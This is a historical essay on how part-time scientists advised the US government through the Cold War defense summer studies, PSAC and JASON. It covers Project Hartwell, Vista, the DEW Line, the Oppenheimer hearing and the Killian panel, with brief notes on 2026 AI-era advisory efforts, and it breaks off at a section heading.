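# JASON and the President's Science Advisory Committee: Part-Time Scientific Advice to the US Government, from the Cold War to Frontier AI

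## Who advised whom: part-time science advice in the Cold War

During the Cold War, university scientists gave the United States government technical advice, much of it secret, through JASON and the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). PSAC was a White House committee of outside scientists that met from 1957 until President Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973. JASON, which began in 1960 and still works for federal agencies each summer, is a group of mostly academic scientists who choose their own members. Its name is not an acronym; Mildred Goldberger, a founder's wife, took it from the Greek myth. Both bodies built on an earlier practice, the defense summer study, in which a few dozen scientists with security clearances worked full time for two or three months on one military problem.

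All of these people advised the government part-time, giving it days or weeks a year while keeping a full-time job elsewhere, usually a professorship. Scientists had advised Washington this way well before 1945. In *Issues in High-Level Science Advising*, the physicist and PSAC member Harvey Brooks writes that the practice became politically important only after the Second World War, as federal spending on research outside the government's own laboratories rose. He adds that it is usually thought to have peaked between James Killian's appointment as the president's science adviser, soon after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites in 1957, and the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963.

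### Scientists the government could not hire

By the late 1940s most of the physicists who had built the atomic bomb and wartime radar were back at universities. The armed services lacked their skills, but few of these scientists wanted to become civil servants. *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* (Holbrow, 2006) explains that summer studies let professors work on large defense problems without giving up their academic independence. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes JASON's early members as theorists who had summers off and no laboratories to keep running.

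A series of crises created demand for scientific advice. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948 and tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Congress then quadrupled the defense budget within two years, so sponsors could afford to act on very large proposals.

The advisers came from a small, closely knit group. Most participants in the early studies had worked together at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, or at the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar. They knew which colleagues were good and which were available, and many had friends among the officers they had served with. The war had also taught them that a weapon needs supply, training, maintenance and often a new strategy to be useful, which made them ambitious advisers. Jerrold Zacharias, an MIT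 physicist who helped lead five of the ten major studies that Holbrow lists for 1948 to 1957, recruited from a pool of about 200 scientists, officers and industrial engineers. Six of the ten studies met at MIT, which had hired several of the Radiation Laboratory's best people as permanent faculty.

Some scientists served on more than one advisory body. Zacharias sat on the government's Science Advisory Committee from 1952 to 1957 and then on PSAC, its successor. Marvin Goldberger, a founder of JASON, joined PSAC in 1965. Younger physicists came in through their teachers and colleagues. Richard Blankenbecler's JASON membership, for example, grew out of his university work with Goldberger (Aaserud, 1987, *Interview of Richard Blankenbecler*). This made recruitment quick, but it also meant that the government heard from people chosen through a few friendships.

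It is less clear how long the government needed outsiders. Holbrow thinks their influence fell in the 1960s partly because the Pentagon and the services built up their own experts. But in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012), Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who advised PSAC throughout its life, writes that PSAC itself pressed the agencies to appoint chief scientists, and that those appointments did nothing to reduce the White House's need for its own technical advice. Garwin is hardly a neutral witness, but an agency's scientist still works for the agency, and a president deciding between two agencies' projects may want advice from someone who works for neither.

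### Summer study, standing committee, standing consultants

A summer study brought its participants together for 10 to 12 weeks to work on a single problem. A military service or civilian agency requested the study, and a university usually housed it. The participants split into working groups, wrote a report, and went home. The long stretch of shared time was the format's great advantage. Its weakness was that nobody had the job of following up the report after the group dispersed, and a sponsor that disliked the findings could suppress them, as the Air Force did with those of Project Vista, a 1951 study of the defense of Europe.

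President Truman set up PSAC's predecessor, the Science Advisory Committee, inside the Office of Defense Mobilization on April 20, 1951. President Eisenhower moved it to the White House under its new name on November 21, 1957, according to Physics History Network's *United States. Science Advisory Committee*. Its eighteen members served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two consecutive days each month. *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes PSAC's main purpose as a check on the agencies, whose recommendations to the president were sometimes self-serving. The chairman, who was also the president's science adviser, worked full time and had a staff of about a dozen scientists.

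PSAC did much of its work in panels. There were about a dozen at any time, each with ten to fifteen members, and in all several hundred scientists served on them. A scientist could serve longer on a panel than on the committee itself. Garwin belonged to the panel on strategic weapons throughout PSAC's existence, although Physics History Network's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* lists him as a committee member only from 1962 to 1965 and from 1969 to 1972.

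PSAC's closeness to the president did not guarantee that his staff would use it. In a letter of December 1969, Garwin described a talk by Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the president's national security adviser. Cooper had not known that PSAC existed, although three of its panels were working on the war in the same building at the time.

JASON is closer to a consulting firm. Kenneth Watson, another founder, told a newspaper in 2014 that he and two friends had decided "to start a defense consulting company", a remark that La Jolla Light's *JASON Reborn* (2019) reprinted. The members meet for six to eight weeks each summer and have long met in La Jolla, California. They work there in a guarded room shielded against electronic eavesdropping and write about a dozen reports a session. Finkbeiner counted 30 to 40 members in 2011, while WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret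 Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* (2019) gives about 60. The figures may differ partly because only some counts include the senior advisers.

Unlike other advisory groups, JASON lets its members, rather than government officials, decide who joins, and they may stay as long as they like unless JASON's own management asks them to leave. In 2011 the incoming head, the biochemist Gerald Joyce, had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median length of membership. Sponsors therefore get advisers who remember what an agency tried a decade earlier. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's own committee, drew its 24 members in the early 1970s mainly from defense industries.

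### Status, clearance, sponsor and contracting home

An outside adviser can serve as a temporary government employee or as a contractor, and the adviser's status determines which ethics rules apply. Federal criminal law on conflicts of interest binds employees of the executive branch. The issue came up again in fall 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare led by Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. WXXI News' *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not disclose whether Musk and Luckey were contractors or special government employees, a status for people who serve temporarily. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told the station that men who sell weapons and AI to the Pentagon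 could not give neutral advice on what it should buy. The Pentagon replied that MITRE, the non-profit that runs the study, would apply safeguards.

JASON's members work as contractors who charge by the day, and Joyce called the group "sort of a collective independent contractor". Professors have conflicts of interest too, since many depend on federal research money, but few sell the hardware they assess. PSAC's members considered such conflicts early on and mostly avoided lobbying for science budgets, because they expected it to compromise their other advice.

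Nobody can do this work without a clearance, which is official permission to see classified information and normally covers only what the work requires. All PSAC members held high-level clearances, but the panels on space and intelligence required special ones, and members without them could not sit in. A clearance also restricts what its holder can say. When Truman decided in 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb, secrecy laws prevented the scientists who knew most about the bomb from arguing against it in public or even before Congress. The government can also revoke a clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did to J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954, ending his career as an adviser.

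The sponsor is the agency that asks for a study, pays for it and owns the report. Sponsors and scientists usually negotiate the question. In 2019 the Senate's energy appropriators wanted JASON to assess research on how plutonium ages inside nuclear warheads, for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads. According to JASON (2019), the request was too broad for one summer, and JASON, the NNSA and the appropriators' staff agreed to split it in two.

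JASON's members write their reports independently, but the government controls who can read them. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the unclassified summary of a later study that Congress had also ordered, carries a notice limiting its distribution to the NNSA and its contractors. When the summary first came out, in July 2026, the government had removed every line of the findings. According to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026), the NNSA released a readable copy on August 7 but withheld the full report.

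Forty professors around the country also need someone to hold the contract, pay them, book their travel and guard their papers. A group's contracting home is the non-profit organization that does this work, together with the government office that holds the contract. JASON's first non-profit was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-backed think tank, where David Katcher recalled serving as the group's executive secretary for seven years (Aaserud 1986, *Interview of David Katcher*). The Stanford Research Institute took over in 1973, and MITRE did so later. Universities did the same job for most of the summer studies.

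The government's side of the arrangement matters as much to JASON as the non-profit, because one open-ended Pentagon contract long allowed other agencies to order studies as well. In 2019 the Pentagon canceled the competition for a new one and offered a contract for a single study, an official told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Every other sponsor stood to lose access to JASON, including satisfied ones. *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (Defense News, 2019) reported that the head of the NNSA praised the group's reports when a House subcommittee chairman raised the cancellation at a hearing that April. PSAC had no contractor and was part of the president's own staff, which gave it better access than JASON ever had but left it with no other sponsor if a president lost patience.

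### Technical questions and policy questions

Technical questions are about what is the case or what would work, such as whether seismographs can tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Policy questions are about what the government should do, such as whether it should sign a treaty banning such tests. JASON says it answers only technical questions, working from equations and first principles, and Joyce made a point of reminding sponsors of this.

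Scientists and officials both have reasons to want a line between technical advice and policy. A scientist's authority comes from physics and does not obviously extend to strategy, and an official who asked whether a radar would work may resent a lecture on deterrence. In the early 1950s some military and civilian leaders accused Zacharias, Oppenheimer and two colleagues of meddling in policy outside their expertise.

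But a strictly technical answer can be close to useless. The director of Project Lexington, the 1948 summer study on nuclear-powered aircraft, limited its members to the question of feasibility. They concluded that such an aircraft could be built but said almost nothing about whether anyone should want one, and the Air Force pursued the idea until 1961. The historian Zuoyue Wang, who considers the nuclear bomber a billion-dollar waste, argues that PSAC's most valuable contribution was its sense of what technology could not solve. *The Jasons*, a Physics Today review of Finkbeiner's book on the group, raises a darker version of the worry by repeating her joke about a physicist awaiting execution, who offers to explain why the guillotine has jammed after two other prisoners have gone free because of the fault.

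Technical advice also becomes policy advice once it reaches someone with a decision to make. Each year PSAC's strategic panel told the president how the Army's latest missile defense would perform and how an enemy could defeat it. These engineering assessments were also arguments against building the system, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on one memo, "We must get PSAC out of strategy."

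JASON has the same difficulty, whatever it tells its sponsors. The NNSA used a two-page JASON assessment from 2019 as part of its justification for making new plutonium cores for warheads. The assessment urged the government to restart production "expeditiously". The 2026 summary reports that the existing cores are aging slowly, which may weaken the case for making them in large numbers, but it still recommends building up some capacity to produce them. Both documents recommend what the government should do. The line is probably best understood as a rule about which questions an adviser will accept, since it doesn't describe the resulting advice very accurately.

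### The cases by date

- **1948 to 1952:** Scientists ran the first defense summer studies, from Project Lexington to the 1952 study behind a chain of radar stations across the Arctic.
- **1954 to 1963:** Killian, then president of MIT, led a panel on surprise attack that reported to Eisenhower in March 1955. PSAC followed in 1957 and had its most influential years.
- **1960:** About twenty physicists, mostly theorists, formed JASON.
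- **1966 and 1967:** JASON members studied an electronic barrier against infiltration in Vietnam and the likely results of using tactical nuclear weapons there.
- **1969 to 1973:** PSAC members clashed with the Nixon White House over missile defense and the supersonic airliner, and Nixon abolished the committee.
- **1970 to 1973:** Protesters confronted JASON members over the war. Parallel Narratives' *Science Against the People* quotes a statement, signed by about sixty scientists at one meeting, that condemned colleagues who had worked on it and cited JASON by name.
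- **1973 to 2026:** JASON looked for new members and sponsors. It broke with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in 2002, and Nautilus' *Essentially Annihilated* records a new Pentagon contract that June. After the Pentagon withdrew in 2019 the NNSA stepped in, and Congress, as FAS's *JASON Abides* (2020) recounts, directed the Pentagon to keep using the group.
- **1995:** A JASON study found that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the next year.
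- **2016 to 2026:** Governments appointed part-time advisers on AI. Project Meridian is among the latest of these efforts; its panel, according to Defense Daily's *Tech Execs, Former Defense Officials Picked For Pentagon's Project Meridian*, includes technology executives and former defense officials.

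## The defense summer studies of 1948 to 1952

In 1948 about twenty scientists and engineers spent the summer at Lexington, Massachusetts, working out whether a nuclear reactor could power an aircraft. The question required physicists, metallurgists, aeronautical engineers and economists, and no single institution employed them all. Most could leave their jobs only briefly, and more of them were free in summer than in any other season. According to *The Summer Study* (Marvin and Weyl, 1966), a history of the practice, this is how the format began. Marvin and Weyl were research officials in the Navy, which held 18 such studies between 1948 and 1966, so they knew the format firsthand and had some stake in its reputation.

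### Lexington's narrow question

The Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force wanted to know whether nuclear aircraft were feasible, and MIT ran the project under contract. Its director, the chemical engineer Walter Whitman, limited the group to technical feasibility, so the scientists could not ask whether another technology might keep an aircraft in the air just as long with less trouble. Holbrow found only one remark about practical drawbacks in their report: "crashes may occur, and the site of the crash will be uninhabitable."

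Marvin and Weyl describe a somewhat wider assignment, which included the military gains that nuclear flight might bring, and they think most of the study has held up well. But they too concede that nobody at Lexington made a matching forecast for the chemically fueled aircraft and rockets that nuclear flight eventually had to compete with. With such a forecast, the Air Force might have seen the problem years before it gave up.

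Jerrold Zacharias, Whitman's deputy, came away with a low opinion of the exercise. He later joked, "Summer Studies and some are not", punning on "summer" and "some are".

### How Hartwell worked

Two years later the Navy asked MIT for help finding better ways to detect submarines that were fully submerged or running on a snorkel, an air pipe that lets a submarine use its diesel engines just below the surface. The Soviet submarine fleet was growing, and in a war the new NATO alliance would depend on supplies from America.

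Zacharias, whom MIT had asked to lead the study, thought the question too narrow. He persuaded the chief of naval operations, the Navy's most senior officer, to change the subject to the security of overseas transport. Cargo can be protected by sinking submarines, but also by using ships too fast for submarines to catch. Ships that load and unload quickly make more crossings and spend less time as targets in port. The broader subject let the group study ports, mines and air transport as well as weapons.

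Project Hartwell had 33 full-time members, who worked at MIT's field station in Lexington from early July to the end of August 1950. Zacharias recruited them from his usual pool. He cared more about finding people who could take on an unfamiliar problem than about finding submarine experts, because he thought a specialist could come in for a day to answer questions. He believed that members should never speak for an employer or a discipline, and that every study needed one or two especially independent people to keep the others honest.

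Zacharias deliberately kept the daily routine loose. He explained the problem and its setting, helped the members divide into working groups, and left each group to reshape its part of the question and look for answers. His MIT colleague Albert Hill recalled that the members were Zacharias's equals and that "we would have thrown him out" if he had kept writing instructions on the board.

The aim in a good summer study was to keep work going day and night, seven days a week. Marvin and Weyl estimate that even at that pace participants need about a month to get to know the problem and one another before they produce anything, which would have left Hartwell roughly four productive weeks. In 1966, a study of 30 to 50 people cost $100,000 to $150,000 a month if everyone drew a normal salary. At that rate Hartwell would have cost $200,000 to $300,000, though it probably cost less at the time.

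The members' best-known proposal was to place microphones on the seabed to pick up the noise of distant submarines. The system would use the deep sound channel, which scientists had discovered only recently. Sound travels more slowly in colder water and faster under higher pressure, so somewhere below the warm surface layer is a depth at which it travels slowest. Sound waves bend toward that depth, and low-pitched sounds can stay near it for hundreds of miles because they lose little energy to the surface or the bottom. The Hartwell group also proposed nuclear depth charges for attacking submarines at sea, small nuclear bombs for attacking their bunkered bases, a fleet of fast cargo ships, and new harbor facilities to speed up loading. Its final report was MIT's *Report on Security of Overseas Transport* (1950).

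Much of this was carried out. The Navy built the seabed network, called SOSUS (Sound Surveillance System), and the country got a new class of fast merchant ship, the Mariner. The report also outlined many of the Navy's later antisubmarine programs, including hunting with helicopters, radars designed to detect snorkels, and torpedoes that fly through the air before entering the water.

### Did the Navy adopt everything?

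Holbrow writes that the Navy adopted all of Hartwell's recommendations, but Marvin and Weyl, who were Navy officials, disagree. They write that the Navy did not follow through on proposals to shorten the time that transports spent in port, disperse port facilities or strengthen harbor defenses, and that in some cases the delay had lasted until 1966. Holbrow lists the redesign of harbors among Hartwell's results, but its main purpose was to turn ships around faster, which Marvin and Weyl include among the proposals the Navy did not carry out.

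The officials' account is more reliable. They wrote only sixteen years after the study, and they had reason to make the Navy look responsive. In November 1959 the chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer, also said he feared that many recommendations were overlooked, and he ordered a list of all recent ones with the action taken on each. The reports he named were more recent than Hartwell, but his order suggests that the Navy did not simply do as its scientists advised. In 1958, eight years after Hartwell, the Navy had also held another summer study on protecting merchant ships from submarines.

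The claim is therefore too strong. Nearly all the proposals the Navy neglected came from the part of the question that Zacharias had added. The Navy readily built what it would itself operate against submarines, but it did much less about ports. The cargo ships are the exception, though Marvin and Weyl credit Hartwell only with the last bit of persuasion needed to start that program.

### Vista and the report that disappeared

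The scientists of Project Vista met in Pasadena in 1951 to find ways of defending Western Europe against larger Soviet armies. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) managed the work. Holbrow names the Air Force as the study's sponsor, while Marvin and Weyl say that the Army organized it. In either case, the Air Force had enough control over the report to suppress it.

Vista's most contentious recommendation was to give the Army small nuclear weapons for use on the battlefield. Uranium and plutonium for bombs were scarce, and the Air Force wanted them for the Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force on which American defense policy then relied. Air Force officers argued that every battlefield weapon would leave less material for the bombers. When they learned that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had already opposed the hydrogen bomb, had advised the group on the subject, they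 took the proposal as another attempt by him to weaken the bomber force.

The Air Force refused to accept the report, and its personnel destroyed the copies or sent them to Washington, where they disappeared in the Pentagon. Because the recommendations were secret, the participants could not discuss them with anyone outside the project, and the civilian officials who might have taken them up never heard of them. Critics could have read an open report, but so few people knew about this one that the Air Force did not have to explain why it rejected it.

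It is hard to say how much this reduced Vista's influence. Marvin and Weyl emphasize Vista's call for forces able to fight a limited war. General Maxwell Taylor made the same case in a book eight years later, and they conclude that little had apparently changed by then. But Holbrow counts battlefield nuclear weapons for the Army among Vista's outcomes, along with better air support for ground troops. The Army may well have got the nuclear weapons without Vista. Vista is still a strong exception to Marvin and Weyl's idea that no summer study can fail completely because the members go home and pursue the ideas themselves. The Vista scientists could pursue very little of those ideas in public, or even with colleagues who held the right clearances but had not taken part.

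### The Lincoln study and the Arctic radar line

The Air Force had less success in the argument over air defense. In 1951 it asked MIT for research on the subject, and MIT agreed only if a summer study, Project Charles, could first look at the problem more broadly than the Air Force wanted. Charles led to the Lincoln Laboratory, a permanent research center that MIT ran for the Air Force, and to SAGE, a network in which a computer would process radar data as they came in. No existing computer was fast or reliable enough, so the Air Force paid to develop one called Whirlwind.

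Air Force leaders liked the laboratory and the computer but did not want a large defense network. They believed that 70 percent of Soviet bombers would get through the existing system and that no amount of money would improve it much. Such pessimism about the existing system was not unusual; in February 1953 a State Department official estimated that 65 to 85 percent of Soviet atomic bombs would reach their targets. The dispute was over whether science could lower these percentages.

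Zacharias and several friends thought that it could, including Oppenheimer, the physicist I. I. Rabi, the Caltech physicist Charles Lauritsen and the radio scientist Lloyd Berkner. Radar stations in the Arctic could detect bombers hours before they arrived, but the stations needed a way to send the warning south, and long-distance radio was unreliable in the far north. Researchers had recently found that radio signals would travel long distances if they bounced off a layer of the upper atmosphere, and the group believed that this solved the problem. Meanwhile, in the winter of 1951 to 1952, Berkner and Rabi took part in Project East River, a study of civil defense. It concluded that shelters and evacuation could help only if people had several hours' notice, which was another reason to put radar in the Arctic.

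The plan reached the newspapers before the decisive study began. In May 1952 the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop described MIT's secret air defense work in a series summarized in Time's *Maginot Line of the Air*. They wrote that the United States had in effect no air defense and that the Soviet Union would be able to cripple the country within two years. They also reported that the Air Force was resisting the plan.

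That summer Zacharias led a special study at the Lincoln Laboratory to build the case. Its members worked out how a radar line might operate and recommended starting on test stations at once. Cost was an obstacle, because for much of the year only aircraft could reach the sites. Much of the expense came from the number of people at each base. Zacharias recalled a colleague's complaint that military bases needed cooks for the drivers and drivers for the cooks. The scientists invented automatic equipment so that a few men could run the radar and the radio and do the cooking. Marvin and Weyl credit this work and the idea of the radar chain to Project Charles, which Zacharias also helped lead, while Holbrow gives most of the credit to the 1952 group.

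Berkner then bypassed the Air Force and took the group's ideas to the State Department and the National Security Resources Board, a White House agency that planned for wartime mobilization. The board's chairman, Jack Gorrie, wanted them because nobody could plan shelters, evacuation or the protection of factories without knowing how much warning of an attack there would be. On September 24, 1952, he handed out a paper at a meeting of the National Security Council, where the president and his senior officials discussed defense and foreign policy. Secretary of State Dean Acheson (1952) wrote a record of the meeting that day.

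Gorrie told the council that three to six hours of warning was now possible, which the same scientists had thought out of reach two years earlier. He asked for $100 million at once and said the full system might cost another $250 million a year for three to four years. The acting defense secretary expected the cost to be vastly higher and said that other scientists of equal standing disputed the technical claims. Truman made no decision that day but encouraged the members to see Gorrie's evidence.

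Gorrie attributed the evidence to scientists from four projects, Lincoln, Charles, Hartwell and East River, and to RAND, a research organization that worked mainly for the Air Force. Zacharias had directed Hartwell and the Lincoln study and had been associate director of Charles, and Berkner and Rabi had been at East River. The council was therefore hearing largely from one circle of friends rather than from four independent groups, which gave some weight to the acting defense secretary's remark that equally reputable scientists disagreed.

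On October 14 Truman told the Defense Department and Gorrie's board to write a policy together, and he approved the result on December 31, three weeks before he left office. The *Statement of Policy on an Early Warning System*, submitted by Gleason, the council's acting executive secretary, required the Defense Department to build a system giving three to six hours of warning by the end of 1955. The department set aside $20 million for that year and $75 million for the next, which together came close to the $100 million Gorrie had requested. Holbrow describes this as the order to build the Distant Early Warning Line, or DEW Line, but the statement only provided money for test stations in the far north and did not specify where the finished line should run.

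In February 1953 an Air Force major brought the study's final report to the State Department. According to Carlton Savage's notes of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation*, the major said that the Army, Navy and Air Force all rejected the far northern line. It would have gaps that no one could close, the Soviets could too easily fool it with false signals, no fighter aircraft would be near enough to support it, and Canada would not cooperate. The services wanted a line near the 60th parallel, which in their view would give three and a half to four hours of warning and so satisfy the new policy. RAND had also severely criticized the northern proposal, although Gorrie had cited RAND in support of it only five months earlier.

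President Eisenhower confirmed Truman's decision to build the DEW Line, as the scientists had wanted, and the stations went up along the 70th parallel, about 200 miles north of the Arctic Circle. The military still had misgivings. According to the State Department's published record of a later council meeting, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, praised the outside studies but warned that approving one program early would limit the military's options. A history by the Institute for Defense Analyses, written for the Pentagon, describes a mood in which money seemed no object and officials quickly approved several very expensive projects, including the DEW Line.

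The line began full operation in July 1957 with 58 stations. Twenty-five men died building it. One estimate puts its lifetime cost at $7 billion in 2004 dollars, or about $1 billion in 1952 consumer prices, which is close to the total Gorrie gave the council. The two figures don't cover the same things, but they give little support to the warning of vastly higher costs. A more serious problem was that the line was designed to spot bombers and could not warn of missiles, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik three months after it opened.

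### The Fortune article and the Oppenheimer hearing

Some Air Force leaders resented losing an argument to outsiders the Air Force had paid. In May 1953 Fortune magazine published an anonymous article, "The Hidden Struggle for the H-Bomb", which accused Oppenheimer of a persistent campaign to reverse American military strategy. According to the Nuclear Museum, Charles Murphy, an Air Force reserve officer, wrote the article and worked with Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that summer. Holbrow adds that Air Force leaders gave Murphy information.

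Murphy gave the scientists a sinister name, ZORC, for Zacharias, Oppenheimer, Rabi and Charles Lauritsen. He accused them and Berkner of taking over the Lincoln study and using it to weaken the bomber force. There was some truth in this. The four did want a different strategy, because they feared that a country able to answer an attack only with its bombers would be under pressure to strike first. They had also arranged the 1952 study to make a case they already believed. But the officials who heard that case were free to reject it, and most of the study's members thought the work worthwhile.

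In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission told Oppenheimer that it was suspending his clearance and listed 24 allegations, most of them about his earlier ties to Communists. At his request, a board of three held a hearing in the spring of 1954. Its lawyers questioned Zacharias, Rabi and Lauritsen closely, and with some hostility, about Vista and the Lincoln study. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported the testimony of an Air Force general named Wilson, who had gone to the director of intelligence about a "pattern of action" by Oppenheimer that he considered unhelpful to national defense. David Griggs, a geophysicist who had been the Air Force's chief scientific consultant, said that Oppenheimer was the only scientist he knew whose loyalty he seriously doubted. Griggs also testified that Zacharias himself had written ZORC on a blackboard at a meeting, but Oppenheimer's defenders disputed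 this.

On May 27 the board recommended, with one member dissenting, that the commission revoke the clearance. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review* records that the commission agreed on June 29 by four votes to one, and that many scientists saw the decision as an attack on the value of expert advice. They had reason to, because the board's majority did not find Oppenheimer disloyal but held that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb had harmed the country's security whatever his motives. The majority also expressed concern, which Time's *A Matter of Character* took to be about his efforts to shift air power from offense to defense. By this reasoning, an adviser could lose his clearance over advice the government had asked for if officials later decided it had been harmful.

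The commission's majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and did not hold his advice against him. The other three men went on advising. By October 1954, less than four months after the vote, Zacharias was running another large secret study for the Navy, and he kept his seat on the government's Science Advisory Committee. The hearing did not drive scientists out of summer studies. It may have made them more careful about what they said there, though that would be hard to prove from the record.

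### Other studies up to 1957

Hartwell's success made the format popular, and in 1951 alone the services began at least five studies. Marvin and Weyl disagree with Holbrow about some details. The table uses Marvin and Weyl's date for Nobska, which Holbrow places in 1957. It lists Holbrow's sponsor for East River, although Marvin and Weyl name the Army. Holbrow also counts James Killian's panel on surprise attack among the studies, although it met in Washington.

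| Study | Date | Sponsor | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troy | 1950 | State Department | Propaganda and Soviet radio jamming | Center for International Studies at MIT |
| Metcalf | 1951 | Navy | Military uses of infrared detection | Clearer research priorities; early support for the Sidewinder missile |
| Michael | 1951 | Navy | Undersea warfare | Hudson Laboratory, for underwater sound research |
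| Charles | 1951 | Air Force | Air defense of the United States | Lincoln Laboratory and SAGE |
| East River | 1951–52 | Federal civil defense agency | Civil defense | Pressure for early warning; advice to spread out industry |
| Lamplight | 1954–55 | Navy | The Navy's part in air defense | Computer-based command systems at sea |
| Nobska | 1956 | Navy | Nuclear submarines | Main features of the Polaris submarine missile |
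| Monte | 1957 | Navy | Sea mines | Little progress by 1962 |

Marvin and Weyl consider Nobska the best example of what a summer study could do. Its members realized that solid-fuel missiles, warheads that would soon be small enough, and existing ship navigation systems could be combined into a weapon that a submarine could carry. They sketched the main features of Polaris very quickly. Yet the group's warnings about sonar research went unheeded for two years.

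### Zacharias's rules against the record

Zacharias gave many talks about what he had learned, including one at Harvard in 1961. His main advice was to choose a broad problem, get the best people, give them enough time and direct them loosely.

The case for giving a study a broad problem is good and rests mainly on the contrast between Lexington and Hartwell. Lexington's members answered their question correctly and still left the Air Force with a bad idea. But Zacharias thought a study that was free to range widely should also have a small core of questions it had to answer. At Hartwell that core was still the detection of submarines, and the work on it produced SOSUS. Vista's breadth got its members into trouble, because a study of the whole defense of Europe was bound to reach the question of who should get the plutonium. The Lincoln study covered the air defense of an entire continent,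 but this breadth did little to keep the answer open because its organizers had largely made up their minds.

All four studies had excellent people, most of them from the same small pool, so the quality of the members cannot explain why the results differed so much. Zacharias's advice on how to mix them is more useful. He wanted a steering group of at least five, with some real disagreement among them, and thought the group should matter more than the director. But the leading members of the Lincoln study already agreed about bombers and the Arctic, and critics such as those at RAND objected from outside. A skeptic or two in the steering group might have dealt with the gaps and the false signals before the services raised them.

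Studies seem to need a minimum amount of time, but more time does not ensure success. Experience with the Navy studies suggested that two months was barely enough, three was better, and busy people could hardly manage five. Lexington lasted the whole summer, longer than the more successful Hartwell, but the extra weeks did not make up for a badly framed question. A five-month study was still possible. Lamplight kept 87 people at work full time from October 1954 to February 1955, and the Navy acted quickly on many of its recommendations.

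Loose direction suited Hartwell, whose members would not have accepted anything else. Whitman's mistake at Lexington, which is often cited as the contrasting case, was to restrict the subject, and a director could do that while leaving the scientists free to work as they liked. The Lincoln study is harder to classify. Murphy said that a few men had steered it, and they had certainly organized it for a purpose, but nobody has shown that they forced its members toward a conclusion they didn't share.

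The sponsor's own interests, which this advice leaves out, did much to decide what happened to the reports. In 1949 the Navy had lost its planned large aircraft carrier and with it a share in strategic bombing, so it welcomed a study that gave it a bigger role. The Air Force already had the leading role and feared losing money for it. Zacharias warned that a study's leaders would need the stamina to defend its conclusions before committee after committee. The Lincoln scientists had that stamina, and they also had the support of Gorrie, whose agency needed the radar line for its own work. Vista's scientists had no such ally outside the Pentagon and were not free to seek one.

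## From the Killian panel to the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1954 to 1963

President Truman already had a Science Advisory Committee, but the scientists who wanted the Arctic radar line reached him through a mobilization board. The committee was part of the Office of Defense Mobilization, which managed production for the Korean War. *Presidential Science Advice* (Simmons, 1975), a memo for a White House aide that relies partly on insiders' memories, traces this modest arrangement to a failed 1950 proposal for a presidential science adviser. Some scientists and the Pentagon's research board had opposed the idea.

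The committee's members included Oppenheimer, Killian and, from 1952, Rabi. According to Rigden's *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (2007), Truman never asked them for advice, and they nearly resigned together before deciding to see whether Eisenhower would make better use of them. In March 1953 they warned Eisenhower that the country was vulnerable to surprise attack, but he took a year to ask for their help.

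### The Killian panel

Early in 1954 Trevor Gardner, a civilian who oversaw research for the Air Force secretary, read in a RAND study that a Soviet surprise attack might destroy 85 percent of the Strategic Air Command's bombers. He complained to Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and the committee's chairman, that its members were ignoring such problems. On March 27 DuBridge took the committee to meet Eisenhower, who told them about a new Soviet long-range jet bomber, the Bison, and asked how the country could avoid being surprised.

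Killian recommended a task force, and on July 26, less than four weeks after the Atomic Energy Commission had voted to strip Oppenheimer of his clearance, Eisenhower authorized him to recruit one. The president was about to give 42 scientists access to the government's most sensitive secrets, even though the influence of scientists as a profession may have been declining. In its guide to PSAC's records, LexisNexis describes such a decline in these years and says the Oppenheimer dispute sped it up.

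Killian's Technological Capabilities Panel had three main groups. Marshall Holloway of Los Alamos led ten people who studied offensive weapons, Leland Haworth of Brookhaven National Laboratory led twelve on continental defense, and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, led six on intelligence. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, ran a smaller group on communications. Between September 13, 1954, and February 4, 1955, they held more than 300 meetings and briefings and visited every major part of the defense and intelligence establishment.

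Welzenbach writes in *Science and Technology*, an article on the origins of the CIA's science directorate, that the members saw all of the nation's defense and intelligence secrets. That may be an overstatement, but such broad access was unusual. That spring the Harvard lens designer James Baker chaired an Air Force panel but could not tell it about a secret British flight over a Soviet missile range, because its members lacked the clearance. Baker then joined Land's group, which could ask the agencies for everything they knew.

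The work was only loosely part-time. Killian expected the group heads to give it their full attention for months, and his first choice to lead the intelligence group dropped out because his employer would not release him. Land gave up his leave in Hollywood, where he was advising Alfred Hitchcock on three-dimensional films. He believed a committee should fit into one taxi, so he kept his group small. He later recalled that generals and admirals in charge of intelligence could not answer the group's questions.

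### Edwin Land and the U-2

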